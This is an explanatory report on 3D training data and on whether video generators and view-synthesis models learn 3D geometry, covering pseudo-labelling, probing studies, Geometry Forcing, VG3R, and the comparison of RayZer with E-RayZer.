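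3D models also keep improving with more data. Deitke and colleagues trained Zero123, which starts from the image generator Stable Diffusion and so is another case of 2D pretraining, to draw an object from a new angle. Its quality was still rising at 10 million objects. In the VGGT-Ω experiments, Wang and colleagues increased the number of training sequences from about 2,000 to 2 million while keeping the total amount of training roughly constant. The average error in 3D point positions fell from 0.275 to 0.073, or by about a third for each tenfold increase in data. So useful 3D models don't need as much data as video generators, but they would still benefit from more.

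### How software turns video into 3D data

In five of the seven datasets in the table, the 3D information comes from software that processed ordinary video. These are pseudo-labels, and Reizenstein and colleagues describe how they made theirs for CO3D:

1. A worker films an object while walking in a full circle around it, and the software takes 100 evenly spaced frames from the video.
2. A structure-from-motion program matches points between frames and calculates the camera pose for each frame, along with the 3D positions of the matched points.
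3. A separate network marks which pixels belong to the object.
4. With the camera poses known, the program compares frames again to estimate a depth for every pixel.
5. It places the object's pixels in space at those depths and keeps the points on which several frames agree.
6. People grade a sample of the results, and a classifier trained on their grades judges the rest.

This took almost two hours per video and 43,819 GPU hours in total. The team discarded 18% of the videos because the camera poses were inaccurate. Only 30% of the remaining videos passed the check on the 3D points.

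The software extracted the objects' shape from parallax already in the footage, without anyone measuring them, so the boundary between 2D and 3D data depends partly on processing. In *3D & The Bitter Lesson*, Ma reports that people at a 2025 computer vision conference were excited about using reconstruction in this way to expand the supply of 3D data. Software makes this practical at a scale that manual work could not. *KilometerVision* (2026) estimates that a person needs about six hours to trace the camera's route through one hour of video on a map, and the trace doesn't record which way the camera was pointing. The project's software computes both position and orientation for walking tours already on YouTube.

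Only a small share of available video is suitable for producing 3D data. For SpatialVID, Wang and colleagues filtered a sample of Panda-70M, a collection of 70 million clips, and only about 10% of the sample passed. They instead searched YouTube for words such as "walk", "tour" and "drone", and rejected videos in which the camera stood still or only zoomed. The VGGT-Ω team started with about 40 million videos. An AI model rejected half as too difficult to reconstruct and another 40% as likely to give inaccurate results, often because the camera moved too little. After further checks, 800,000 sequences remained, or 2% of the original number.

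### How label errors carry over

A small error in a camera's estimated pose can cause a large error in depth. When the camera in the earlier example, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, moves half a metre sideways, a building 50 metres away shifts by 10 pixels in the image. If the software's estimate of the camera's direction is off by a tenth of a degree, it can attribute about 1.7 of those pixels to rotation and compute the depth from the other 8.3, which puts the building at about 60 metres. The same error changes the estimated distance of an object 5 metres away by only about 9 centimetres.

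A network trained on many labels can average out random errors, but it will learn recurring ones. Mirrors are a likely source of recurring errors. When the camera moves, a reflection shifts just as a real room behind the glass would, so software that relies on parallax will tend to reconstruct a room there. Checking that the frames are consistent doesn't catch the error, because they are all consistent with a real room.

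Errors can also pass from one model to the next. Wang and colleagues obtained the camera poses and depth for SceneScribe-1M from MegaSaM, a program that starts from the depth estimates of two other networks. Another model then used MegaSaM's output to track points through 3D space. An error in the initial depth estimates can therefore affect the tracks and any model trained on them.

Wang and colleagues compared MegaSaM with their VGGT-Ω labelling process on Sintel, an animated film with exactly known depths. MegaSaM's depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the true value for 77.2% of pixels, compared with 99.3% for theirs. They left out moving regions and 8 of the 23 sequences, so both figures are for the easier parts of the film. SpatialVID's labels come from an adjusted version of MegaSaM, which may be more accurate than the one they tested.

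VGGT-Ω achieved this accuracy partly by keeping only labels that were very likely to be correct. In particular, it discarded depth labels wherever the scene was likely to be moving. This is a sensible way to get clean geometry, but it leaves few labels for the moving parts of a video, where most of the physics happens.

Label quality and coverage can matter more than the number of objects. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the same reconstruction model on different datasets and tested it on held-out objects. On five of six measures, a version of CO3D with 40,000 objects gave better results than MVImgNet, which has 220,000. MVImgNet's videos show each object from only some sides.

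### Simulated scenes and human choices

Simulation avoids most labelling errors because the computer already has the position of everything in the scene. It also makes many views easy to produce. Deitke's team rendered more than 100 million images of the objects in Objaverse-XL for one experiment. But somebody still has to build the objects, and errors in the scene lead to errors in the labels. The VGGT-Ω team dropped two synthetic datasets that the original VGGT had used, because their backgrounds had fake geometry and gave invalid depths.

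Simulated images also differ from real photographs, where objects are often far away or partly hidden. In *SAM 3D*, Chen, Chu and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem by training their model in stages. The model, developed at Meta, produces the complete 3D shape of a chosen object from a photograph. They first trained it on renders of 2.7 million synthetic objects, then pasted synthetic objects into real photographs to create 61 million examples with clutter and obstructions.

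For the last stage, the team needed 3D shapes for real objects in real photographs. Most people can't build a 3D model but can recognise a good one, so annotators chose the best of eight candidate shapes for each object, rejected it if it was still poor, and otherwise lined it up with a point cloud of the scene. Professional artists built shapes for some of the hardest cases. The chosen shapes went into the next round of training, and the improved model supplied better candidates. The model eventually produced about 80% of the annotated data. The team ended up with about 3.14 million shapes for almost a million photographs.

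After each training stage, the model was tested on 1,000 shapes that artists had made from photographs, and scored from 0 to 1 on how closely its surfaces matched theirs. It scored 0.135 after training on synthetic objects, 0.171 after the pasted ones and 0.234 after the real photographs. Almost two thirds of the improvement therefore came from data that people had chosen or made.

However, these labels are informed guesses. A photograph of the front of a chair doesn't show the back, so an annotator has to pick whichever back seems most likely. The artists who made the test shapes had the same problem. A high score shows that the model's output matches a skilled person's guess about the hidden side, which could be wrong.

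### What World Labs trained Atlas on

Despite the shortage of 3D data, World Labs pretrained its Atlas model from scratch on 3D data as well as text, images and video. It announced Atlas in September 2026 and, according to World Labs' *Research & Insights*, released it on 12 November. World Labs reports that Atlas typically reconstructs a real scene faithfully from two or three images and does better than leading models trained only for 3D reconstruction.

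If so, a mixture of data can beat 3D data alone, although differences in model size and computing power could also explain the result. Developers would have to train comparable versions of Atlas with and without video to measure what it contributes.

In a small test in the VGGT-Ω paper, Wang and colleagues replaced a tenth of the training on labelled data with training on unlabelled video, and the error fell only from 0.073 to 0.070. This isn't strong evidence against learning from video, because the network had already learned geometry from labels. The unlabelled stage mainly taught it to give the same answer when frames were blurred, partly hidden or reordered, and didn't require it to predict what would happen next.

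### Why data on mass, friction and contact are scarcer still

Li's claim covers geometry, material properties and physical annotations, but geometry is much less scarce than the other two. Liu and colleagues compare eleven datasets of 3D objects and list the labels in each. The labels include meshes, camera poses, point clouds, bounding boxes and captions, but no masses or friction coefficients. Tu and colleagues label surfaces in DL3DV-10K as reflective or transparent, but this describes only how they look, which doesn't determine mass, since a shiny grey cube could be solid steel or painted foam.

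Processing more video helps much less here than with shape, because footage often contains no evidence of an object's mass. The shortage is therefore worst for some of the properties that are hardest to infer from video.

Contact forces are a good example. Suppose someone holds a 300-gram glass between two fingers and the friction coefficient is 0.5. Friction at the two fingertips has to support the glass's weight of about 2.9 newtons, so each finger must press with at least 2.9 newtons:

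$$2\mu N = mg \quad\Rightarrow\quad N = \frac{0.3 \times 9.81}{2 \times 0.5} \approx 2.9 \text{ newtons}$$

Pressing with 10 newtons would look almost the same, apart from slightly flatter fingertips, which the fingers themselves may hide from the camera. A robot that learned from the video would see that the glass stayed up, but it wouldn't know how hard to squeeze. The Brown article argues more generally that video from a single camera lacks the information about contact that skilled hand movements require, however much of it there is. Its author expects progress to come from a combination of 3D recordings, simulations and possibly touch sensors. (Recordings of robots' actions are scarce too.)

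Simulators can assign a mass and a friction coefficient to every object, but someone has to choose the values. Measuring them for real objects takes a scale and a force sensor, so uploaded videos rarely come with these measurements.

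## Whether video generators represent 3D structure internally

Shape is easier to infer from ordinary video than mass or absolute size, so it is a good test of what video generators have learned about the 3D world. Researchers look for information about shape in the networks' internal features.

### Reading shape from frozen features

In December 2025, Huang and colleagues used their small probe to look for 3D points, depth and camera poses in the frozen features of several models. Each model had its own probe of the same design. The probe reads four frames, the first frame of a clip and three others at least five frames apart, and combines information within and across frames. The team used about 11,000 videos of objects from CO3Dv2, the second release of CO3D, and about 6,000 videos of places from DL3DV, keeping a tenth of each set for testing.

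They tested four generators: Wan2.1-14B and Open-Sora 2.0, which were the strongest; the older CogVideoX; and Aether, a version of CogVideoX that other researchers fine-tuned on 3D tasks. They also probed V-JEPA, which predicts features instead of pixels, and two controls. The controls were DINOv2, an image model, and Fast3R, a network that learned from 3D data to output point maps.

| Features from | Point error, DL3DV | Point error, CO3Dv2 | Depth error, DL3DV | Depth error, CO3Dv2 | Pose 5°, DL3DV | Pose 5°, CO3Dv2 | Pose 30°, DL3DV | Pose 30°, CO3Dv2 |
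|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1-14B | 1.051 | 0.284 | 0.323 | 0.151 | 0.136 | 0.200 | 0.660 | 0.736 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 1.306 | 0.391 | 0.445 | 0.196 | 0.115 | 0.096 | 0.607 | 0.643 |
| Fast3R (3D-trained) | 1.379 | 0.262 | 0.514 | 0.145 | 0.134 | 0.272 | 0.637 | 0.769 |
| Aether | 1.566 | 0.501 | 0.574 | 0.249 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.527 | 0.571 |
| V-JEPA | 1.576 | 0.439 | 0.613 | 0.214 | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.558 | 0.619 |
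| CogVideoX | 1.748 | 0.485 | 0.608 | 0.231 | 0.061 | 0.051 | 0.486 | 0.569 |
| DINOv2 (images) | 2.814 | 0.559 | 0.534 | 0.209 | 0.013 | 0.051 | 0.245 | 0.508 |

For each pair of frames, the pose error is the larger of the angular errors in the camera's rotation and its direction of movement. The 5° score is the share of pairs with a pose error below a threshold, averaged over all thresholds from 0° to 5°. The 30° score uses thresholds up to 30°. Lower errors and higher pose scores are better.

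On DL3DV, Wan2.1's features gave a point error 24% lower than Fast3R's, even though Fast3R was trained on 3D labels. Fast3R did slightly better on CO3Dv2, but its training data included CO3D. The probe replaces Fast3R's own output layers, so these results compare the models' features and don't show that Wan2.1 reconstructs scenes better than Fast3R does in normal use.

DINOv2, an image model, did surprisingly well at depth, with a lower error on CO3Dv2 than V-JEPA, CogVideoX and Aether. It did much worse on point error, which measures how accurately the probe places all four frames in one shared space. The weaker video models' advantage over DINOv2 was therefore in how the views fit together. Only Wan2.1 and Open-Sora 2.0 were also better at depth on both datasets.

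### Layers, model size and 3D fine-tuning

Huang and colleagues tested three layers and four noise levels in the diffusion models. The best features always came from the middle of the network, with a little noise added to the clip, though not the lowest level tested. They suggest that early layers haven't yet formed high-level features, while late layers specialise in producing the pixels of each frame. The noise level may matter because removing very little noise requires little information about the scene, while heavy noise hides the scene.

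Larger models did not reliably encode more geometry. On a smaller set of object videos, the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 had a point error 23% lower than the 1.3-billion version, but CogVideoX's error was 2% higher with 5 billion parameters than with 2 billion. Wan2.1's developers had also added high-quality, high-resolution footage for the larger version, which may explain the difference. The researchers knew of no public generators that differ only in the amount of training data, so they couldn't test whether more video alone improves geometry.

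Fine-tuning on 3D tasks also had mixed effects. Aether's point error was about 10% lower than CogVideoX's on DL3DV but about 3% higher on CO3Dv2. Most of Aether's fine-tuning data showed large synthetic scenes from games and simulators, so the model may have become better at representing places and slightly worse at representing objects.

### How much the probe scores establish

The scores measure agreement with labels produced by VGGT, not with measured scenes. VGGT used every frame of a clip to produce them, and Huang and colleagues consider them much more accurate than the labels that came with the datasets. But if VGGT treats a reflection as a real room behind the mirror, a probe that makes the same error is scored as correct. The scores also ignore absolute size.

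Pose accuracy was low at the strict threshold. A model with an error of 4.3 degrees on every pair of frames would score about 0.136, the same as Wan2.1 on DL3DV. In the earlier example of a building 50 metres away, an error of a tenth of a degree shifted the building's estimated position by 10 metres. Wan2.1's features therefore give a rough estimate of the camera's path, at least with this probe. Fast3R scored about the same, so the probe's small size and limited training data may partly explain the low scores.

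The probe itself accounts for some of the measured 3D accuracy. Halving the probe's width raised Wan2.1's point error on DL3DV from 1.051 to 1.317. The errors of DINOv2, V-JEPA and Fast3R also rose, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

The DINOv2 control shows that a good description of single frames is not enough for the probe to get these results. DINOv2's features are even better than the generators' for finding the same point in two views, the first step in recovering shape from parallax, but the probe couldn't turn them into an accurate shared 3D scene.

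The control does not rule out other explanations. Wan2.1 processed many frames of each clip before the probe took the features of four, so those features, unlike DINOv2's, could contain information from the frames in between. V-JEPA also had access to neighbouring frames, and its point error fell between those of DINOv2 and Wan2.1, so the extra frames may account for part of the gap.

Huang and colleagues did not test a network with Wan2.1's design and random weights. This would be a useful further control because the network would receive the same frames without having learned anything from video. Their results are good evidence that strong generators contain readable 3D information, but they don't show how much of it comes from training rather than from the input and the architecture.

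### A generator whose features showed no geometry

A similar test a few months earlier had the opposite result. In *Geometry Forcing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) froze a generator called the Diffusion Forcing Transformer and trained a network to predict depth from its features. The network's output contained no meaningful geometry. They concluded that generators trained only on raw video often fail to learn 3D structure.

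The two teams tested very different models in different ways:

| | Huang and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Wan2.1, 14 billion parameters | Diffusion Forcing Transformer, seven layers |
| Footage it learned from | A large, varied collection | RealEstate10K, a set of property tours |
| Probe | Attention within and across frames, then outputs for points, depth and pose | Output for depth only |
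| Labels | VGGT | VGGT |
| Compared with | An image model and a 3D-trained model | The same generator after alignment with VGGT |

Wu and colleagues trained their probe for 2,500 steps with a batch size of 4, which is rather short for a network that starts from random weights. They judged the result from the reconstructed scenes instead of comparing error scores with those of an image model. This makes it hard to tell how much of the failure came from the generator and how much from the probe. The generator failed the test even though it had the camera pose of every frame as an input in addition to raw video.

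The findings are compatible, since a small model of property tours can lack geometry that a far larger model has. Huang and colleagues also found large differences among big generators. On CO3Dv2, CogVideoX's point error was only 13% lower than the image model's. The studies suggest that video training can produce readable 3D structure but doesn't guarantee it. Running both probes on both generators would show how much the choice of probe matters.

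### What alignment with a 3D model improved

Wu and colleagues then tried to put the missing geometry in. Their method, Geometry Forcing, continues to train the generator on video while pushing its features towards those of VGGT. The training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{video}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{angle}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{scale}}$$

The first term is the usual flow-matching loss. For the second, a small network converts the generator's features into VGGT's format, and this term falls as the two sets of features point in more similar directions. The third covers the features' magnitude, which the second ignores. Another small network receives only the direction of the generator's features and is trained to reproduce VGGT's features in full. A simpler loss, the squared difference between the two sets of features, made the videos far worse.

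Alignment lowered the main measure, Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), from 364 to 243 for 256-frame videos. A lower FVD means that the statistics of the generated videos are closer to those of real ones. Users also rated how well objects kept their shape, appearance and position, giving the original model 2.73 out of 5 and the aligned model 4.44.

These gains don't all come from geometry. Aligning the same generator with DINOv2 lowered FVD to 297, achieving more than half of the improvement. Reprojection error, the distance between where a reconstructed 3D point should appear in a frame and where it does appear, fell from 0.3575 to 0.3337 with both VGGT and DINOv2. Users did notice a difference, and gave the DINOv2 version 3.55 for object consistency.

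VGGT learned from 3D labels, so a generator aligned with it has not learned from video alone. The experiment still shows that a generator can produce better video when its features resemble those of a 3D model. Wu and colleagues list the small scale of their tests as their main limitation. A large generator that already encodes geometry might gain less from alignment.

### Turning generators into 3D reconstructors

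If a video generator's features already contain geometry, a model should need relatively few 3D labels to learn to extract it. Huang and colleagues tested this by training two versions of VGGT from scratch, one using DINO features and the other using frozen Wan2.1 features, on each of their two datasets. On DL3DV, the point error was 2.751 for the DINO version and 1.034 for the Wan2.1 version. The Wan2.1 version trained on less than a tenth of the data usually outperformed the DINO version trained on all of it. Both datasets are much smaller than the original VGGT's training data, so the advantage may shrink when 3D labels are plentiful.

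*VG3R* (2026) adapts the generator itself. It keeps the original weights of the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1 fixed and trains a smaller set of added weights to output depth. New output heads predict the camera for each frame and a correction to the depth. The finished model reconstructs a video in a single pass instead of many denoising steps.

VG3R's results are competitive with VGGT's. On Bonn, a set of indoor videos, its average depth error was 3.7% of the true depth, compared with 5.5% for VGGT. On 7-Scenes, a dataset of rooms, its reconstructed surfaces were off by an average of 1.8 centimetres, compared with 2.1 for VGGT. VGGT was much more accurate on NRGBD, another set of rooms, with an average error of 1.0 centimetre compared with 3.2 for VG3R. VGGT's camera paths were also more accurate on footage with moving people.

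VG3R's fine-tuning was small only compared with training a generator. It used 11 datasets and about 5,000 GPU-hours (about 40 hours on 128 GPUs), and it started from weights that other researchers had already trained to predict depth. The final scores are therefore weak evidence of what Wan2.1 had learned from video alone.

A separate control experiment is more informative because it includes the random-weights comparison that the probing study lacked. The researchers twice trained the same network to estimate depth, starting once from Wan2.1's weights and once from random ones, with the same data and number of steps. Both versions kept Wan2.1's pretrained encoder, which compresses the frames. The researchers tested both on 79 clips from datasets not used in this training. The score combines the share of reconstructed points within 5 centimetres of the true surface with the share of the true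 surface within 5 centimetres of a reconstructed point. To isolate depth, they supplied the true camera poses and fitted each clip's scale and offset.

The pretrained network scored 75.3 and the random one 45.9. What Wan2.1 learned from video clearly helped. But the random network was still improving when training stopped, while the pretrained one had levelled off, so some of the gap may reflect how quickly each version learned.

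When the pretrained network received one frame at a time, its score dropped to 49.2. Its depth also became inconsistent from frame to frame, and correcting the scale of each frame separately would have added 18.0 points. With whole clips as input, the same correction added 5.4 points for the pretrained network and 5.9 for the random one. Consistent depth across frames seems to come mostly from processing the frames together, which a network can learn to do even without video pretraining. Pretraining mainly made the depth more accurate.

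VG3R's camera predictions are also consistent with the probing study's findings about where the network represents geometry. In a shorter training run, the error in camera rotation was 3.8 degrees when the camera head used two intermediate layers as well as the last one, and 7.8 degrees when it used only the last layer.

*Video Generative Models as Geometry Learner* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) adapts the video generator Stable Video Diffusion to estimate geometry from a single photograph. The resulting model, GeoNeXt, treats the photograph as the first frame of a video and generates a depth map and a map of the direction each surface faces as the next frames. It was fine-tuned on only 59,000 synthetic images. On the ETH3D dataset, its depth error was 5.6%, compared with 13.1% for Depth Anything V2, which was trained on more than 60 million images. On the other four datasets, GeoNeXt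 did better on one and Depth Anything V2 did better on three.

GeoNeXt's result is weaker evidence that video teaches geometry than it appears, because Lotus-G did nearly as well after starting from an image generator and using the same amount of fine-tuning data. Across the five datasets, Lotus-G's depth error was at most 0.4 percentage points higher than GeoNeXt's, and on one dataset the two were equal. Pretraining on video therefore gave little advantage over pretraining on images for estimating depth from a single picture. This fits the probing results, in which DINOv2 was good at depth but poor at relating different views.

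### Why generated scenes still change when the camera returns

All of these probing and reconstruction tests give the network real images, and good features for real clips don't guarantee that a model can generate a consistent scene or preserve it. A clip of a static room is already consistent in 3D because a camera filmed an actual room. A generator starts from noise and has to create that consistency itself, including for walls that no earlier frame has shown. It then has to preserve the scene after the first frames have dropped out of its context window, the stretch of video it can process at once.

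A simple way to test whether a video generator represents 3D structure is to turn the camera in a full circle, because the last frame should match the first. In the test by Wu and colleagues, a circle takes 256 frames, or about 1.4 degrees per frame. A model that turned 1% too little at every step would end 3.6 degrees short, though no two neighbouring frames would look wrong.

The test started from the opening frames of 100 clips and compared the first and last frames using FID, a statistic that is lower when two sets of images are more alike. FID was 297 for the original generator and 272 after alignment with VGGT, a reduction of only 8%. Alignment with DINOv2 raised it to 315. The best result, 190, came from a rival method, VideoREPA, which also had the highest reprojection error. FID compares the two sets of frames as groups, so it doesn't check whether each scene returned to its own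 starting point. It is also noisy with only 100 clips. The 8% reduction is therefore weak evidence that alignment reduced drift.

*Geometry-Aware Implicit Memory for Video World Models* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides a longer test of Wan2.1, the model family that did best in the probing study. It uses MIND, a set of three-minute game-engine videos in which the camera returns to places it has already shown. The model receives roughly the first quarter of a video and generates the rest from the original's sequence of key presses. Another network estimates depth and camera pose for the generated frames, and a score from 0 to 100 measures how well points from one frame line up with the others.

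Wei and colleagues gave Wan2.1 a memory that compresses earlier frames into a fixed number of tokens, and trained the model on MIND in three ways. Without any geometric training signal, the model scored 58.80 on the first-person videos. Applying Geometry Forcing to the generator's features raised the score to 63.40. The score reached 81.70 when they trained the memory itself to reproduce the VGGT features of earlier frames, given only each frame's camera pose. Other memory designs on the same generator did worse, and their scene layouts drifted within the first hundred frames, about four seconds at the dataset's frame rate.

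The large difference between the last two versions suggests that much of the drift comes from what the model retains about places the camera has left. A generator can have readable depth information in its middle layers for the frames it is processing and still lose the layout of a room once those frames are gone. The result doesn't show whether the generator uses that depth information to draw frames. To test that, researchers would have to alter the information inside the network and check whether the picture changes to match.

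The alignment score measures only whether the generated frames agree with each other, so a high score also doesn't mean that the generated scene is the right one. When Wei and colleagues compared each generated frame with the corresponding frame of the original video, the three versions hardly differed. Their mean squared errors were 0.0628, 0.0623 and 0.0614 on a scale where 1 is the maximum, which corresponds to a typical error of about a quarter of the full brightness range. Some of this comes from small errors in camera position, which shift the whole picture. Even so, the error of the version with the most consistent geometry was only about 2% lower than that of the version without geometric training.

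## Whether 3D structure has to be built into the model

The most consistent version of Wan2.1 in that test relied on VGGT, and so indirectly on 3D labels. Vincent Sitzmann, who leads the Scene Representation Group at MIT, expects that models will eventually no longer need such help. *The Revolutionary Implications of World Models* (Woods, 2026) quotes the prediction in Sitzmann's essay that computer vision in its familiar form "is about to go away".

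### The bitter lesson applied to 3D

Sitzmann's title, "The flavor of the bitter lesson for computer vision", refers to *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Richard Sutton. Sutton concluded from the history of AI that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on people's own ideas about a problem. Early vision programs, for example, looked for edges or tried to break objects into cylinder-like parts. The neural networks that replaced them kept only convolution, which applies the same small filter everywhere in an image, and a few similar assumptions. (That is still some built-in structure, so the lesson favours less of it rather than none.)

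Sitzmann's version for 3D runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent such as a robot has to turn camera images into actions.
2. Depth maps, 3D reconstructions and camera poses are intermediate steps on the way, and people designed them.
3. World models already make predictions without these steps, and they solve a more general problem than the specialised programs do.
4. With enough data and computation, models for acting agents will learn the whole route from images to actions and drop the designed steps.

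The last step of the argument is a forecast based on past cases, and Sitzmann doesn't claim that it has already come true with video generators. He told Woods that these models only output pixels, and "pixels don't control a robot". One of his group's projects generates a clip of a person picking up a mug, tracks the hand through the clip and has a robot copy the movement. Hand tracking is the kind of intermediate step that should disappear if the forecast is right.

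He also describes a "goldfish problem". In a video model of the game Minecraft, a player who looks at a mountain, turns away and turns back may find that the mountain has changed shape or disappeared. According to Woods, solving this will take new architectures that keep a consistent internal map of the world. So Sitzmann seems to accept that an agent needs something like a map, but he doubts that people should decide its format.

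### 3D as something to measure

The reply from Brown University agrees that some tasks vision researchers considered fundamental are turning out to be dispensable, and that simple robot tasks such as navigation may not need them. But it distinguishes 3D as a physical quantity from the digital formats that record it. People invented meshes and point clouds, but a chair has a height whether or not anyone models it. Hospitals treat a CT scan as raw data, even though software reconstructs it from X-ray projections. A digital photograph is also a reconstruction, because software fills in the colours that each point on the sensor didn't record.

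According to the reply, vision also has uses other than action. Engineers use it to measure parts (metrology), and virtual reality needs correct parallax for each eye. An engineer checking whether a bracket will fit needs its length and a margin of error, which a robot's skill at handling the bracket does not provide.

This is a good argument for outputting explicit 3D, but a weaker one for building 3D into the model, because an agent can use a physical property without representing it explicitly. For example, friction is also measurable, but people can walk on ice without knowing its value.

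"Built in" can in fact refer to structure in four different places:

- in the architecture, such as a rule that every camera consists of a rotation and a position;
- in the loss, such as Geometry Forcing's reward for resembling VGGT;
- in the data, such as depth labels, camera poses or a selection of videos in which nothing moves;
- in the output, such as a point map that other software can measure.

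Researchers have tested several combinations of these on novel view synthesis, the task of generating an image of a scene from a new camera position. This task is narrower than controlling an agent, but it lets researchers remove the 3D labels and see what a model still learns.

### How RayZer learns cameras from pixels

Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *RayZer*, trained a model on videos of static scenes without camera poses, depth or any other 3D label. Training works like this:

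1. The program takes frames from one video and splits them at random into inputs and targets. For DL3DV, the collection of filmed places, it uses 16 inputs and 8 targets.
2. A camera network looks at all 24 frames. It outputs one focal length for the video and a pose for each frame relative to a reference frame.
3. A fixed formula converts each pose into rays, which describe the line in space along which each pixel looks.
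4. A scene network turns the input frames and their rays into a scene code, a list of numbers with no built-in 3D meaning.
5. A rendering network receives the scene code and the rays of a target frame, and draws that frame.
6. The loss compares the drawing with the real frame, pixel by pixel and in the features of an image network. Training adjusts all three networks together to reduce it.

The camera network needs the target frames as input, but it can't pass the picture itself to the renderer because the pose is too small to hold it. The pose has nine numbers, while a frame of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values.

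Jiang and colleagues measured image quality as peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = -10 \log_{10}(\text{mean squared error})$$

RayZer scored 24.36 dB on DL3DV (higher is better), which corresponds to a typical error of about 6% of the brightness range. LVSM, a similar model that uses camera poses in training and testing, scored 23.69 dB. Those poses came from COLMAP, a widely used structure-from-motion program, and Jiang and colleagues suspect that its errors lowered LVSM's score. On Objaverse, where the rendering software supplied exact poses, LVSM scored higher, with 32.34 dB to RayZer's 31.52.

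The comparison favours RayZer in one respect. RayZer estimates each target's camera pose from the target frame itself, so it can use whatever pose suits its renderer, while LVSM has to use the pose it is given.

To find out which parts of the design mattered, the team trained altered versions on DL3DV:

| Version | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|
| Explicit poses converted into rays (RayZer) | 24.36 |
| Free camera code, with no set meaning | 23.13 |
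| Explicit poses not converted into rays | 22.73 |
| Scene code computed before the cameras | 13.31 |
| 3D Gaussians in place of the scene code | Training failed |

The free code's squared error was about a third higher than RayZer's, but explicit poses did even worse when the scene network received them as plain numbers. RayZer's advantage therefore came from the rays, which tie each pixel to a direction in space, and not from the pose format alone. Jiang and colleagues think the free code did better than plain poses because it leaked some of the target picture. These results support building a little geometry into the architecture. The failure with Gaussians, the small translucent blobs that Marble also outputs, seemed to show that too much geometry makes learning impossible.

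### Why good pictures don't require correct cameras

Jiang and colleagues plotted RayZer's predicted camera poses and noticed that they don't match the real ones. The loss doesn't require a match. If the camera network output every rotation at half its true size and the rendering network doubled it, the rendered images would be the same. *IRIS* (2026), a later paper on view synthesis, also says that RayZer's cameras mainly have to be compatible with its own renderer.

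The model can also do without cameras to some extent by interpolating. Suppose a video moves down a corridor and frame 5 is hidden during training. The renderer can match the contents of frames 4 and 6, move everything halfway and get a good picture. The only information it needs from the camera network is that frame 5 lies halfway between them. That information wouldn't help it show what is round a corner and out of sight in both frames, but the tests never require this, because the first and last frames of each clip are always among the inputs.

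RayZer also receives each frame's number in the sequence, which makes such messages easy to produce. Shuffling the frames during training lowered PSNR from 24.36 to 20.56 dB, which means the squared error more than doubled. Every video includes the order of its frames, which can help a model either locate the cameras or avoid having to locate them.

Interpolation still requires some geometry, since nearby objects have to shift more than distant ones. RayZer's camera network also learned some real pose information. Jiang and colleagues froze the network and used true poses to train a small probe to read its features. On DL3DV, the probe got 47.6% of rotations right to within 10 degrees, compared with 39.3% when they trained the same network and probe from scratch on pose labels. On Objaverse, the figures were 33.6% and 19.8%. Fewer than half of the rotations on either dataset were still accurate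 to 10 degrees.

RayZer was also tested on new views at poses between those of neighbouring inputs. On Objaverse it scored 27.01 dB, compared with 19.56 dB for copying the nearest rendered input view. This shows that small changes in pose lead to sensible changes in the picture, but a model that interpolates between frames would also do well on this test.

### What a fixed 3D renderer changes

*E-RayZer* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2025) got the Gaussians to work. The model still predicts a pose for every frame, but it replaces the scene code with explicit geometry. A network predicts one Gaussian for each pixel in five input frames, or 327,680 per scene, including its distance along the pixel's ray, size, colour and transparency. A standard formula then draws the Gaussians from the target cameras, so there is no rendering network that could learn to compensate for wrong poses.

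With a fixed renderer, errors in geometry become errors in pixels. In the earlier parallax example, a point 5 metres away shifts by 100 pixels. If the network puts the point at 10 metres, the formula shifts it by only 50, and the loss penalises the difference. (The scale ambiguity remains.)

Zhao and colleagues also removed the frame numbers, and they retrained RayZer with E-RayZer's newer architecture and training schedule. That leaves the scene representation as the main difference between the two models. Both learned from DL3DV:

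| Test set | Poses within 5°, RayZer | Poses within 5°, E-RayZer | PSNR, RayZer | PSNR, E-RayZer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL3DV | 0.0% | 72.0% | 21.4 | 20.3 |
| WildRGB-D (objects) | 0.0% | 84.5% | 25.9 | 24.3 |
| ScanNet++ (rooms) | 0.0% | 7.7% | 20.5 | 20.1 |

RayZer produced images with higher PSNR on all three test sets, although its estimated camera poses were almost never correct. PSNR doesn't measure whether a model has learned 3D structure, and anyone using it to choose between these models for 3D accuracy would wrongly choose RayZer.

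RayZer's features contain geometric information despite its zeros. Zhao and colleagues trained a version of VGGT on pose labels, starting from scratch, from RayZer or from E-RayZer. The share of DL3DV poses within 5 degrees was 79.6% from scratch, 84.4% from RayZer and 87.3% from E-RayZer. So RayZer had learned much of what a pose estimator needs, but it didn't represent that information as real poses. E-RayZer's fixed renderer made the model output real poses and also improved its features somewhat.

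Explicit geometry made the model harder to train. E-RayZer's accuracy at 5 degrees was only 4.0% when training included difficult examples from the start. Its training therefore begins with frames that show nearly the same view and gradually moves to frames that overlap less. By default, a network trained on 3D labels measures the overlap, so the default version's 72.0% accuracy isn't strictly free of 3D supervision. But a version that measured overlap with DINOv2, which has no 3D training, reached 73.2%, so E-RayZer can learn without 3D labels.

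E-RayZer also did well against a version of VGGT trained with labels. It had more poses within 5 degrees on all eight datasets that neither model had trained on, though at 15 degrees it led on only four. When Zhao and colleagues trained both models on a mixture of seven datasets, the labelled model was ahead at 5 degrees on eight of nine test sets. In this case, the advantage of labels grew with the variety of the training data.

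Supporters of Sutton's lesson can point to image quality instead. In *Scaling View Synthesis Transformers* (2026), Kim, Ryu, Sitzmann and colleagues report that models without explicit geometry now beat traditional ones at view synthesis, and that their own version does so with much less training computation than the previous best. "Without explicit geometry" describes how these models represent the scene, but LVSM, one such model, still needs a camera pose for every image.

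### Whether a camera code works in another scene

Mitchel, Ryu and Sitzmann (2025), in *True Self-Supervised Novel View Synthesis is Transferable*, propose a test that doesn't require the model to use real poses. A camera code that means "turn 20 degrees to the left" should produce that movement in any scene. They extract camera codes from one video, use them to render views of another scene, and estimate the camera path in the result. If this path matches the one in the original video, the codes transfer. A code that means "halfway between frames 4 and 6" will fail, because those frames show something different in the other scene.

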